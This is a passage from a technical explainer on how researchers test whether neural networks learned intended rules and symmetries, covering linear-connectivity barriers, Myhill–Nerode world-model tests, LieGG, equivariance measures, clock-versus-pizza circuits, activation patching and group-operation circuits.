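The best copy got only two in three of the swapped sentences right, so none had reliably learned the grammar. Scores also varied so much between copies that a tester can't certify a training method from a single run. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that which one it reaches depends on small chance differences.

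Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same 100 copies. For two trained networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the loss of the networks in between:

θ_α = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

If the loss is 0.4 at both ends and 0.9 at the midpoint, a barrier of height 0.5 separates the two networks. Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. They found little or no barrier within either group and a clear one between the groups. When they sorted all the copies into two clusters by these barriers, the clusters predicted the HANS scores, although they had measured the barriers on ordinary MNLI data. The flatness of the loss around each network was a much poorer predictor.

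Similar clusters appeared in networks that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. During training, networks near the edge of the weaker cluster sometimes moved into the better one, but those near the weaker cluster's centre became more firmly settled there, so more training won't always fix a bad rule.

Even the better cluster tended to use a different shortcut instead of the right rule. Its models were sensitive to sentence structure, but they tended to treat any complete phrase from the first sentence as a consequence of it. This shortcut fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the artist slept. The clusters also scored somewhat differently on ordinary data, so the ordinary test gave some sign of the difference between them. In image classification, as Juneja and colleagues note, earlier work mostly found that separate runs end up in the same low-loss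 region once their neurons have been matched. A barrier is a hint that two runs may use different rules, but it doesn't identify either rule.

These experiments describe one small model from 2018. Their scores shouldn't be attributed to the language models of 2026, which have far more training and probably handle the doctor and lawyer example easily. A high HANS score from a current model would still be weak evidence, because the sentences have been public since 2019 and follow a few templates that could be in its training data. Recent models have the opposite fault on multiple-choice questions, where they respond to the order of the options even though it should not matter. The design of the test still applies to current models. It needs new pairs of sentences that share their words, with the second sentence following from the first in only half of the pairs.

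### Sequences that lead to the same place

Two taxi routes can reach the same corner by different turns. The same turns are possible from there on, so a network that predicts routes should treat the two alike. No group of transformations connects them, but the test has the same two parts as it does for a symmetry. It checks whether the network treats routes alike when they allow the same continuations, and whether it distinguishes them when they don't.

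A deterministic finite automaton makes this precise. It has a finite number of states, and each new symbol either moves it from one state to the next or is invalid. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are valid after both, assuming the automaton has no redundant states. We can therefore tell two states apart without inspecting the automaton, by finding a continuation that is valid from only one of them.

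That continuation may be long, so checking only the next symbol isn't enough. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If a network gives every column a probability of one seventh regardless of the board, its move is legal whenever no column is full. With columns 1,000 discs high, no column is full in more than 99 percent of states.

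Longer continuations can show that a network wrongly treats two different states as the same. Suppose two boards differ only in that column 1 has two free places on one and one on the other. One disc in column 1 is legal on both boards, but a second is legal on only one, so the sequence "1, 1" tells them apart. Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest distinguishing continuations the Myhill–Nerode boundary. They compare the true boundary with the network's, counting a symbol as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 0.01.

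- *Compression* uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* uses two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are truly so.

They trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then the turns. One training set contained shortest routes, a second contained shortest routes calculated after randomly changing the street lengths, and a third contained random walks.

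| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These networks navigate very well by the usual standards. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination. But when Vafa and colleagues gave each of its turns a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, or detour, the share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 69 percent. Training journeys averaged about 41 symbols, so at that rate roughly a third of journeys would include a detour. Roughly a third failed, so a single detour apparently ruined most of the journeys it occurred in. The network trained on random walks still completed 74 percent of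 journeys when three turns in four were detours.

The low scores may not mean that the first network has no map. Distinction recall is a harsh measure for this network because a perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. The measure would count those turns as forbidden even if the predictor had a flawless map. The low compression score is stronger evidence against a map, since the shortest way from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. But compression is all or nothing for each pair of routes. If one continuation has a probability of 0.011 after the first route and 0.009 after the second, the pair scores zero.

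The detour experiment is more persuasive because it needs no threshold, although it takes the network to places where shortest routes never go. Vafa and colleagues also checked whether a good map with occasional errors could explain their results. They drew the map implied by the random-walk network's journeys and got streets with impossible directions. Correct journeys with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

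The training data mattered. In the board game Othello, a network trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as someone forced an unusual move, while one trained on synthetic games did well. The architecture alone therefore can't explain the failure. Training only on good play does little to teach a network what is possible after bad play.

They also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21, and the other models' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The measures also work only for worlds with finitely many states and known rules, which excludes most of what people ask language models about.

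### Training the network further

A network may have learned the right states even if its performance on the one task it trained on doesn't reveal this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore give the network a new task with very little data and examine its predictions for inputs that the data doesn't cover.

1. Assign each state of the world a label, 0 or 1, at random.
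2. Train the network further on a few inputs with these labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and count how often two inputs get the same prediction.

Two numbers summarise the result:

R = probability of equal predictions for two inputs in the same state

D = 1 − probability of equal predictions for two inputs in different states

Some idealised cases show how to read them.

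| What the network goes by | R | D |
|---|---|---|
| The true states | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coarser groups, each made of several states | 1 | Below 0.5 |
| A separate guess for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 |

D is 0.5 in the ideal case because two states with random labels get the same label half the time. A network that gives the same answer to every input has an R of 1 and a D of 0. In Othello, the networks tended towards the middle row, grouping boards by their legal next moves instead of by the position of the discs. That grouping is enough to predict a legal next move, but it loses information that other tasks need.

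For numerical answers, the probe measures how well the prediction for one input can be worked out from the prediction for another, and compares this with a reference learner that knows the true state. In the main experiment, a transformer learned to predict planets' positions accurately in simulated solar systems, even ones it had never seen. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the planets' relative positions, relative velocities and masses, but the transformer's extrapolations did not follow this state closely. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on a planet, it predicted the forces poorly. The formula that best described its predictions was nonsensical and changed with the set of solar systems they used. They conclude that the network had pieced together heuristics for particular tasks and had no single law.

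The evidence that the network did not learn Newton's law is good, but the conclusion that it learned "only heuristics" is less secure. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet follows a Keplerian ellipse. A network that had learned Kepler's geometry would predict every orbit in that domain correctly without representing force. For predicting orbits, such a rule would not be a heuristic, because it would fail only if the task changed. A planet much lighter than its sun also follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so its positions reveal little about the size of the force, though they do reveal its direction.

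The probe's result depends on the further training as well as on the network. Different learning rates, amounts of data or choices of which layers to adjust could lead the same network to extrapolate differently, and a failure might mean that the right state is present but hard to reach in a few steps. A network can also contain information that it doesn't use reliably. A simple linear readout recovered the current intersection from the taxi networks' activations in more than 90 percent of cases, although the networks behaved inconsistently after equivalent routes. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better probe scores also did better when trained for new tasks that depend on the state. A bad score is therefore a practical warning to anyone who plans to reuse a network in this way, even if the reason for the score is unclear.

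## Examining the mechanism inside the network

Networks A and B give identical scores on every clean digit, but a tester can tell them apart by reading their weights, without running any images. Rotating B's upright template by 90 degrees and subtracting it from B's 90-degree template leaves zeros everywhere except a 5 in the top-left corner. The tester can use that 5 to predict which specks will cause failures.

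Behavioural tests are enough if the network only needs to give consistent outputs on familiar inputs. Examining its internals is worth the effort when competing rules give the same output on every available input, or when the network will receive inputs that nobody can sample in advance.

Most networks don't contain four tidy templates, so testers need indirect methods. Most of these still run the network on a sample of inputs, and they are better at refuting a claim than confirming it. Saliency similarity is among the weakest, because C and B with perfect templates both get a perfect score.

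### Recovering the transformations a network ignores

The Lie derivative measures how fast the output changes under a transformation the tester chooses. In *LieGG*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022) instead calculate which transformations leave the output unchanged.

A continuous transformation such as a rotation consists of many tiny steps. Each step moves a point x to x + t·hx, where t is tiny and the matrix h, the infinitesimal generator, sets the direction. Under such a step, the network's output F changes at the rate

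Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · hᵢⱼ · xⱼ

If the transformation doesn't change F's output, this sum is zero at every data point. The training software can compute the gradients ∂F/∂xᵢ, so each data point gives one linear equation for the unknown entries of h. LieGG stacks these equations into the network polarization matrix, which has a row for each data point and a column for each entry of h. Any h that solves all the equations is a null direction of this matrix.

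For example, F(x, y) = x² + y² depends only on the distance from the origin. Its row at the point (x, y) is

(2x², 2xy, 2xy, 2y²)

The entries (0, −1, 1, 0) solve every such equation, because −2xy + 2xy = 0, and they generate rotations. For F(x, y) = x² + 4y², the row is (2x², 2xy, 8xy, 8y²) and the solution is (0, −4, 1, 0). This solution generates motion around an ellipse, so it is a rotation mixed with a distortion.

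Usually, no h solves the equations exactly for a trained network. LieGG therefore uses singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much they change the output across the data, and keeps the directions whose singular values are near zero. Two numbers summarise the result. Symmetry variance is the smallest singular value squared, divided by the number of data points. Symmetry bias is the distance between a kept direction, scaled to length 1, and the closest generator of the true symmetry. The bias is 0 for the circle above and 0.51 for the ellipse.

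Moskalev and colleagues consider only linear transformations of the image plane, which have four unknowns, whereas an unrestricted search on 28-by-28 images would have 614,656. They first smooth the images so that the pixel values change gradually.

They trained a 2-layer perceptron and a 6-layer network with four times as many weights on rotated MNIST digits. Neither network was fully invariant. LieGG recovered something close to a rotation for both, but the shallow network's version also contained scaling and shear, so the shallow network's output was steadiest along a path that slightly distorts the digit. A true rotation gradually departs from that path.

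In a larger comparison, networks with lower symmetry variance tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.49, and the correlation for symmetry bias was −0.31. Neither correlation is close to −1, so networks of equal accuracy could have learned noticeably different symmetries. Training the same architecture in different ways produced similar symmetries in the last two layers but different ones in earlier layers, so the output is a poor guide to where a network becomes invariant.

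If every singular value is clearly above zero, the network isn't exactly invariant to any continuous transformation in the search. A near-null direction proves less because, like the Lie derivative, it describes only small steps from the sampled inputs. For the same reason, LieGG can't find quarter turns. It also assumes that the output should stay the same when the input is transformed. When Schlesinger and colleagues tested LieGG on a network whose output correctly turned with the input, the symmetry variance was 0.44, compared with almost zero when the same network's output was invariant.

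LieGG can sometimes expose a false invariance that nobody suspected. Total ink doesn't change under any transformation that preserves area, so Network C would have three independent null directions instead of just the one for rotation, and a network with constant output would have all four.

### Comparing a layer's activations before and after a turn

Testing a hidden layer for equivariance is hard because nobody knows in advance how its features should change when the input is rotated. Schlesinger and colleagues avoid specifying this change. If a layer h is equivariant to a rotation g, then h(gx) = g′h(x) for some invertible g′, so the activations for x and gx determine each other. If either fails to determine the other, the layer is not equivariant.

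Their first method, MIME, measures this with mutual information. The entropy H(Y) is the number of bits needed on average to specify the activations Y, and the mutual information I(Y; Y′) is the number of those bits that the transformed activations Y′ supply. The score is

NMI = 2·I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′))

It equals 1 exactly when each set of activations determines the other, so a score below 1 rules out equivariance.

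Schlesinger and colleagues tried it on all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels, so they had no sampling error. They used the Sobel filter, which is the left-to-right brightness filter described earlier, and the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides.

| Turn | Sobel filter | Laplacian filter |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.195 | 1.000 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
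| 270° | 0.195 | 1.000 |

Away from the borders, the Sobel filter gives no response to a blank image or to one with a single horizontal edge. After a quarter turn, the edge is vertical and the filter responds to it, but still not to the blank image, so the original response can't determine the response after the turn. A half turn changes the sign of the response, which is easy to reverse, so the score for the half turn is 1 even though no one specified the sign change in advance.

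A score of 1 does not establish equivariance. For example, a layer might respond to every turned digit twice as strongly as to the upright one, whatever the angle. A test that compares upright digits with each turned version would give a score of 1 at every angle, because doubling is reversible. But a quarter turn of an upright digit doubles the activations, while a further quarter turn leaves them unchanged. The rule g′ for a quarter turn would have to map both the original activations and their doubles to the doubles, so it can't be invertible. Testing digits that start in each of the four orientations would reveal the problem.

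A layer can also pass the test without having learned anything about rotation. If it gives each image a random serial number, that number identifies the image and therefore its rotated version, so the score is 1. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) makes the related point that equivariance alone allows a representation that compresses nothing, as well as one that discards all information about the action it should represent.

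Shuffling the pairs helps to expose codes that only identify individual inputs. When Schlesinger and colleagues removed the filter, so that each image served as its own code, randomly matched pairs shared 16 bits, as many as the true pairs did. A perfect score is therefore uninformative when almost every input has its own code, which is normal for the continuous activations of a real network. They avoided this problem on the small images by grouping similar outputs, but the grouping affects the score. The Sobel filter scored 0.195 with grouped outputs and 0.51 with the full outputs.

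For real networks, they use a second method, CKALE, which compares patterns of similarity.

1. Run a batch of inputs and make a table of the inner products between their activations at one layer.
2. Make the same table for the transformed inputs.
3. Centre both tables and calculate the cosine of the angle between them.

If g′ is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects the feature space, it preserves every inner product, so the two tables are the same and the score is 1. A lower score rules out any orthogonal g′ but not other kinds, because a reversible relabelling of the Laplacian's outputs reduced the similarity score to 0.04 while MIME still gave 1. The doubling layer also has a perfect CKALE score, which ignores the overall size of the activations.

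On point clouds, CKALE ranked the networks correctly, while the Lie derivative measure did not. The CKALE error (1 minus the score) was zero for the network with built-in symmetry, 0.009 for the one trained with augmentation, 0.042 for the one trained without it and 0.46 for the untrained one. Augmentation also raised the last layer's score on most of the tasks tested, but not on colouring grey photographs. However, CKALE is not very sensitive to damage from interpolation, and gives errors hundreds of times smaller than a direct comparison does.

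*SEIS* scores equivariance and invariance separately, whereas CKALE combines them. The equivariance score measures whether a linear map can recover the original spatial pattern of activations, and the invariance score measures whether the pattern stayed in place. In one image classifier, the equivariance score fell with depth from about 0.95 in the early layers, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Schlesinger and colleagues found that SEIS misses equivariance when a rotation also mixes a layer's channels, as it does in some networks designed for rotation.

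Another option is to learn g′ from examples. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, fit a single matrix M that predicts a layer's activations for a turned image from those for the original. In three image models, M explained more than 97 percent of the variance. They combine M with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They train this autoencoder to use the same features in every orientation. In their toy model, it recovered the true features better than ordinary sparse autoencoders when there were many features, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

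### How small Transformers become invariant

Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained Transformers on three-dimensional shapes and then looked for the computations that made the networks invariant. Each network had only two blocks and about 51,000 weights. The researchers varied the number of transformed copies of each shape in training to see which symmetries a Transformer learns from few examples.

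Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, which all preserve angles, were easy for the networks. The networks needed many more copies for groups that also include shears and uneven stretching, and still did worse on them. In one dataset, this can't be because stretching changed the right answer, since the five classes differed only in properties that stretching preserves, such as the number of holes.

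On everyday objects, shifts and scaling needed the fewest copies, rotations needed more, and groups that combine these transformations were harder still. A network that was exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations would also be invariant to both together, so the difficulty must come from training. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of copies covers a larger group more thinly and that small errors add up. They also note that the separate solutions have to share the same parts of the network. Extra attention heads, which let a Transformer make several comparisons in parallel, hardly helped, and the heads didn't specialise in different transformations.

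Their extrapolation tests used these ranges.

| Transformation | Range in training | Range in the extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, with or without reflection | 0° to 90° | 90° to 180° |
| Shift | 0 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Enlargement | ×1 to ×1.5 | ×1.5 to ×2 |

Objects spanned −1 to 1 along each axis, so a shift of 3 was larger than the object. The comparison networks, DeepSets and PointNet, had about as many weights as the Transformer. DeepSets, which processes each point separately and adds up the results, was the least accurate. PointNet also contains small subnetworks that predict how to realign the shape. It was the most accurate overall, but the Transformer was close behind on rotations and slightly ahead on large shifts. All three handled enlargement fairly well. In a separate test on molecules, the Transformers also extrapolated well except on shifts, where they were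 less reliable.

These results are good evidence that the network's rule does not stop working at the edge of the training range. But the test is fairly mild, because every transformation in the larger range is a composition of two from the training range. A rule that works up to twice the training range and then fails would still pass.

The explanation for rotation starts with attention, the step in which each point gathers information from the others. For points xᵢ and xⱼ, written as rows of numbers, the attention score is proportional to

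xᵢ B xⱼᵀ

where B is a matrix that the network learns. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is an inner product and no rotation can change it. Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. Softmax converts each point's scores into attention weights and depends only on the differences between them, so the weights stay the same if rotation preserves those differences. This fits the nearly constant attention weights in the rotation-trained network.

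To handle shifts, the network appears to subtract a landmark point from every point. In the first block, every point attends mostly to the same single point, and often to the same one after the object moves. The attention output points in the opposite direction to the block's input, so when the residual connection adds the two, the result resembles a subtraction. For example, if points lie at 2, 5 and 9 on a line and the first is the landmark, subtracting it gives 0, 3 and 7. Shifting every point by 10 doesn't change these results.

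This pattern rules out the other explanations that the network compares each point only with its neighbours or subtracts the average position. A stripped-down network with residual connections became both accurate and invariant, while one without them did not. However, the account doesn't explain how the network picks the same landmark after the object moves.

LayerNorm is the main component involved in scale invariance. It subtracts the average of a point's features and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become the same list. The residual connection bypasses this step and carries the original size forward, but in the second block the attention output was larger than the residual and reduced the residual's influence. A network that used only normalised attention easily became invariant to scale.

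One of their proofs about scaling establishes invariance only for the predicted label. Under certain conditions, enlarging the object multiplies all the logits by the same positive factor, which doesn't change which logit is largest but does change the confidence. For example, doubling the logits (2, 1) raises the confidence in the first class from 73 to 88 percent.

They also trained networks to predict which way each part of a surface faces, an output that should turn with the object. The attention weights again stayed nearly constant. The next step would be exactly equivariant only if another weight matrix were a multiple of the identity, and it wasn't. The features still transformed almost correctly on the test objects, so the network seems to rely on a property of the data. Its equivariance could therefore fail on very different objects.

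Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave causal tests of these mechanisms to future work. The proposed parts can produce invariance in stripped-down networks, and the activations of the full networks match the explanation's predictions. Neither result shows that the full networks are invariant because of those parts.

### Two mechanisms for the same sum

Addition modulo 59 works like addition on a clock face with 59 hours. It is simple enough that researchers can write whole candidate mechanisms as formulas. It has the same two symmetries as addition modulo 113, since the sum stays the same when we swap a and b or move one unit from a to b.

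In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of Transformer that had learned this task. Both kinds place each number a on a circle, at the point E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. They often use several circles with different values of w.

In the "clock" mechanism, the network adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, and gives each possible answer c the logit

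cos(w(a + b − c))

In the "pizza" mechanism, the network averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average lies in. The logit is then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas are largest at the right answer, and both are unchanged when a and b are swapped. If a decreases by 1 and b increases by 1, the predicted label stays the same in both mechanisms, but the logits stay the same only in the clock. For example, with w = 2π/59, the pairs (10, 10) and (54, 25) both add up to 20 modulo 59. The clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 for both pairs. The pizza gives it a logit of 1 for the first pair but 0.03 for the second, because 54 and 25 lie almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is close to the centre.

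Zhong and colleagues tell the mechanisms apart by comparing how a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so its two gradients are identical. In a clock with one circle, the gradients have a cosine similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Their measure, gradient symmetricity, averages this similarity over a random sample of inputs and answers. A second measure, distance irrelevance, is near 0 if a − b largely determines the right answer's logit and closer to 1 if it has little influence.

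| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The high value in the first row is strong evidence against a clock in that network. The other network's value of 33.4 percent rules out a pure pizza, but it is above the zero that an ideal clock would produce.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two networks use different algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and studied groups of neurons in the first layer after attention. If a network used the clock algorithm, the activations there should lie on a circle. In both networks they instead filled a disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation.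 After a statistical study of hundreds of such groups, they conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They also cite earlier work by McCracken and colleagues that describes all these networks as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of identifying a number from several remainders. In that account, each circle narrows down the answer.

The shared disc is good evidence that the two networks represent their inputs similarly at that layer, but their gradients still differ, at 99.4 and 33.4 percent. This may be because ordinary attention weights depend on a and b, which could make the gradients unequal even if the neurons that follow form a disc. A tester who says that two networks share a mechanism should therefore name the layers and measurements on which they agree.

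Both mechanisms use circles, so the circles alone can't settle the dispute. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that the circles follow from the task, because a network that has learned that addition is commutative and associative will arrange its numbers along a closed loop.

### Intervening on the activations

A pattern inside a network may have little or no effect on its output. Zhong and colleagues found six circles in one pizza network, but three of them contributed little to its predictions. Someone who looked only at the numbers' positions could easily have based an explanation on those three.

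A causal test changes something inside the network and checks a prediction about the output. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes several such changes, including setting a neuron to zero and copying an activation from one run into another (patching).

Patching needs care when the claim concerns a symmetry. Suppose a tester runs the network on an upright 7 and on a 7 rotated 180 degrees, then replaces one layer's entire output in the first run with the same layer's output from the second. If everything later depends only on that layer, the result is the network's ordinary output for the rotated 7, so the tester learns nothing new. An informative patch changes only part of the layer or combines different digits. For instance, if one group of neurons is supposed to hold the orientation and the rest the identity, copying the orientation neurons' values from a rotated 4 into the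 run for an upright 7 should leave the answer at 7.

The tester can also transform the activations directly. Let h be the layers up to some point and F the layers after it. If the network's final output should be invariant, the claim about the mechanism consists of two equations:

h(gx) = g′h(x)

F(g′h(x)) = F(h(x))

The first equation holds if g′ correctly predicts the turned activations, and the second holds if the later layers treat the original and predicted activations alike. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) gives similar equations for networks that predict how a scene will change. Its check of the first layers found only rounding error for symmetries built in on a flat grid, and a relative error of about one in 10,000 for a network that processes three-dimensional points.

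The second equation is an important check when the tester has to learn g′ from data, as Erdogan and Lucic did, because a matrix that explains 97 percent of the variance could miss the 3 percent that the later layers use. The tester should also apply a random rotation of the feature space as a control. If that also leaves the output unchanged, the later layers may not depend on the part of the activations that the tester changed.

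Network B is an example of a failure. Its hidden layer holds four template scores, and a quarter turn of the image should move each score to the next template. The 8 with a speck to its upper right scores 20 on the upright template and 12 on the 90-degree one. After the turn, it should score 20 on the 90-degree template, but it scores 25. Only that template's score is wrong, and setting the template's corner weight to zero removes the error, which confirms that the weight is the cause.

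Zhong and colleagues ran a similar test by deleting all but one of a network's circles. If a network uses the pizza algorithm, this should cause errors wherever a and b are nearly opposite on the remaining circle. The supposed pizza network's accuracy did fall to zero at particular values of a − b, and to 32.8 percent overall. With three circles it was 91.4 percent, because each circle is weak at different values of a − b and the others compensate. The supposed clock network's accuracy didn't depend on a − b, and it reached 100 percent with three circles. These successful predictions are stronger evidence than the gradients alone, but they test only the dependence on a − b, not every step of either mechanism.

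The landmark explanation for shifts can be tested the same way. A tester could run the network on an object and a shifted copy, then insert the attention output from the shifted run into the original run while leaving the residual connection alone. The subtraction would then use the shifted landmark with the unshifted points, so the later layers should receive a displaced shape. If the network's answer stays stable when the displacement is very large, something other than the subtraction must be keeping it stable.

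A single intervention shows how the network behaves on only one input. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out that the result is deterministic for a fixed input and intervention, so the only randomness comes from the choice of inputs and interventions. A tester who draws both at random can bound the rate of failed predictions with the same formula used for the rate of bad orbits.

Interventions can hide a component's role or suggest one it doesn't have. Deleting a component may have no effect because another one takes over, as the pizza network's circles partly do. A patch can also combine activations that never occur together in normal use, so a strange output may reflect that artificial combination instead of the mechanism. Patching between inputs that differ only by the transformation under test reduces this risk.

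### Explanations that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually have to simplify a network before they can explain it, for example by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most or by grouping similar activations together. They then describe the simplified version. If its outputs match the original network's, the description seems to fit the original too.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show that this inference can fail. They trained Transformers on tasks that included matching nested brackets and completing computer code, simplified them in these ways, and compared each simplified model with its original. The two matched consistently better on data like the training set than on tests that required extending the rule to new kinds of example. Some simplified models failed on new examples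 that their originals handled. Others did better than their originals, so an explanation based on them would have overstated how general the original network's rule was.

Variance is a poor guide to how important a direction in a network's representation is, even on familiar data. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that computes one easy feature and one hard one. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance. Recovering the hard feature required at least four directions.

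The same procedure would turn Network B into Network A. The stray corner weight has no effect on the training images, so a tester who fits a simplified network to those images can drop the weight without making the fit worse. The simplified network has four exact copies of one template, so it is invariant to quarter turns on every possible image, and it agrees with B on every clean digit in the dataset. A proof about the simplified network would be correct, but it would not show how B reads an envelope with a speck of ink in the corner.

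Testers should therefore apply the same searches to an explanation as to the network. They can write the explanation as a small program, run it and the network on held-out transformations and known counterexamples, and look for inputs where their results differ. The corner speck is such an input for B, since the program predicts no change between turns but the network's score rises by 5.

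## Proving that a network obeys the symmetry

A proof can cover every input, including those that samples and searches leave untested, because it starts from the network's weights rather than a list of its outputs.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Network B's scores for any two turns of the same image provably differ by at most 5. B has the same templates as Network A except for the stray weight of 5, so B's score for any image is between A's score and A's score plus 5. A gives all four turns of an image the same score, so B's scores for those turns all fall within the same range of 5. If the domain excludes images with ink in the corners, B also gives all four turns the same score.

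The proof compares the real network with an exactly symmetric one and bounds the gap between them. Researchers have used the same strategy on small networks that multiply elements of a finite group, where every input is known and anyone can check the result.

### A task with a single orbit

The six ways of rearranging three objects form a group called S3, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form S5. The product xy means rearranging by y and then by x. A network for computing this product receives x and y and gives a logit to every possible answer z. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs from S5 takes about two seconds and gives its true accuracy without a proof. The task is therefore useful for comparing the accuracy a proof guarantees with the true accuracy.

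The task has a symmetry in each input. If x changes to gx, the right answer changes from xy to gxy, and if y changes to yh, it changes to xyh. A network that follows both changes is bi-equivariant:

f(gzh | gx, yh) = f(z | x, y)

where f(z | x, y) is the logit for answer z. Setting g = x⁻¹ and h = y⁻¹ turns any pair into (e, e), where e is the rearrangement that moves nothing. All 14,400 pairs therefore lie in one orbit, and an exactly bi-equivariant network that is right on one pair is right on every pair.

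The architecture does nothing to enforce this. Each neuron looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, and replaces a negative sum with zero (an operation called ReLU). It then multiplies the result by a third number, which depends on z:

f(z | x, y) = c(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

The sum runs over the neurons, and c(z) is a constant for each answer. Training can set the numbers in the lists l, r, u and c to anything.

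### Matrices or cosets

Two groups of researchers examined the inner workings of such networks and disagreed about what they found. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) describes both accounts and offers a third.

Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the networks use representations. A representation assigns each group element x a matrix ρ(x) so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), and it is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones. They noticed that each neuron's lists are combinations of the matrix entries of a single irreducible representation. They proposed that the network multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y) and then picks the z whose matrix matches the product. They didn't explain how neurons that can only add and apply a ReLU could multiply matrices.

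Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the networks use cosets. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset of that subgroup. In S5, the rearrangements that move the object in place a to place b form a coset. Stander and colleagues found neurons that are each inactive when the product xy lies in a particular coset of this kind. When the product lies outside that coset, the neuron raises the network's scores for all the answers outside it.

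In an idealised version, there is one neuron for each of the 25 choices of a and b, and every active neuron raises the score of each answer it supports by the same amount. For any pair, 20 neurons are active, because the product moves each of the five objects to one place and not to the other four. All 20 raise the score of the right answer, but only 18 raise the score of an answer that has two objects swapped. Real neurons may not all contribute equally, and Wu and colleagues object that the coset account doesn't determine how strongly a neuron responds when the product is outside its coset. It also leaves out the constants c(z).

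Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions on the weights. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the identity, so the networks can't be using cosets in the way Stander and colleagues proposed.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
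|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the lists for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the list for x | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results look much the same for a network where the coset explanation is impossible, so they are poor evidence for it on S5, even though the explanation passed every test. Before running an intervention, a tester should check that a rival explanation predicts a different result.

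### The sign circuit

Wu and colleagues found that a trained network is roughly a sum of separate circuits, each with its own neurons. The smallest uses only the sign of a rearrangement, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. The circuit needs two neurons and the constants:

sign(z) − sign(z)·ReLU(sign(x) − sign(y)) − sign(z)·ReLU(sign(y) − sign(x))

At most one of the two ReLU terms is above zero, and together they give the absolute difference, so the expression equals

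sign(z) · (1 − |sign(x) − sign(y)|)

If x and y have the same sign, the bracket is 1. If their signs differ, it is 1 − 2 = −1. In both cases it equals sign(x)·sign(y), so the circuit computes sign(x)·sign(y)·sign(z).

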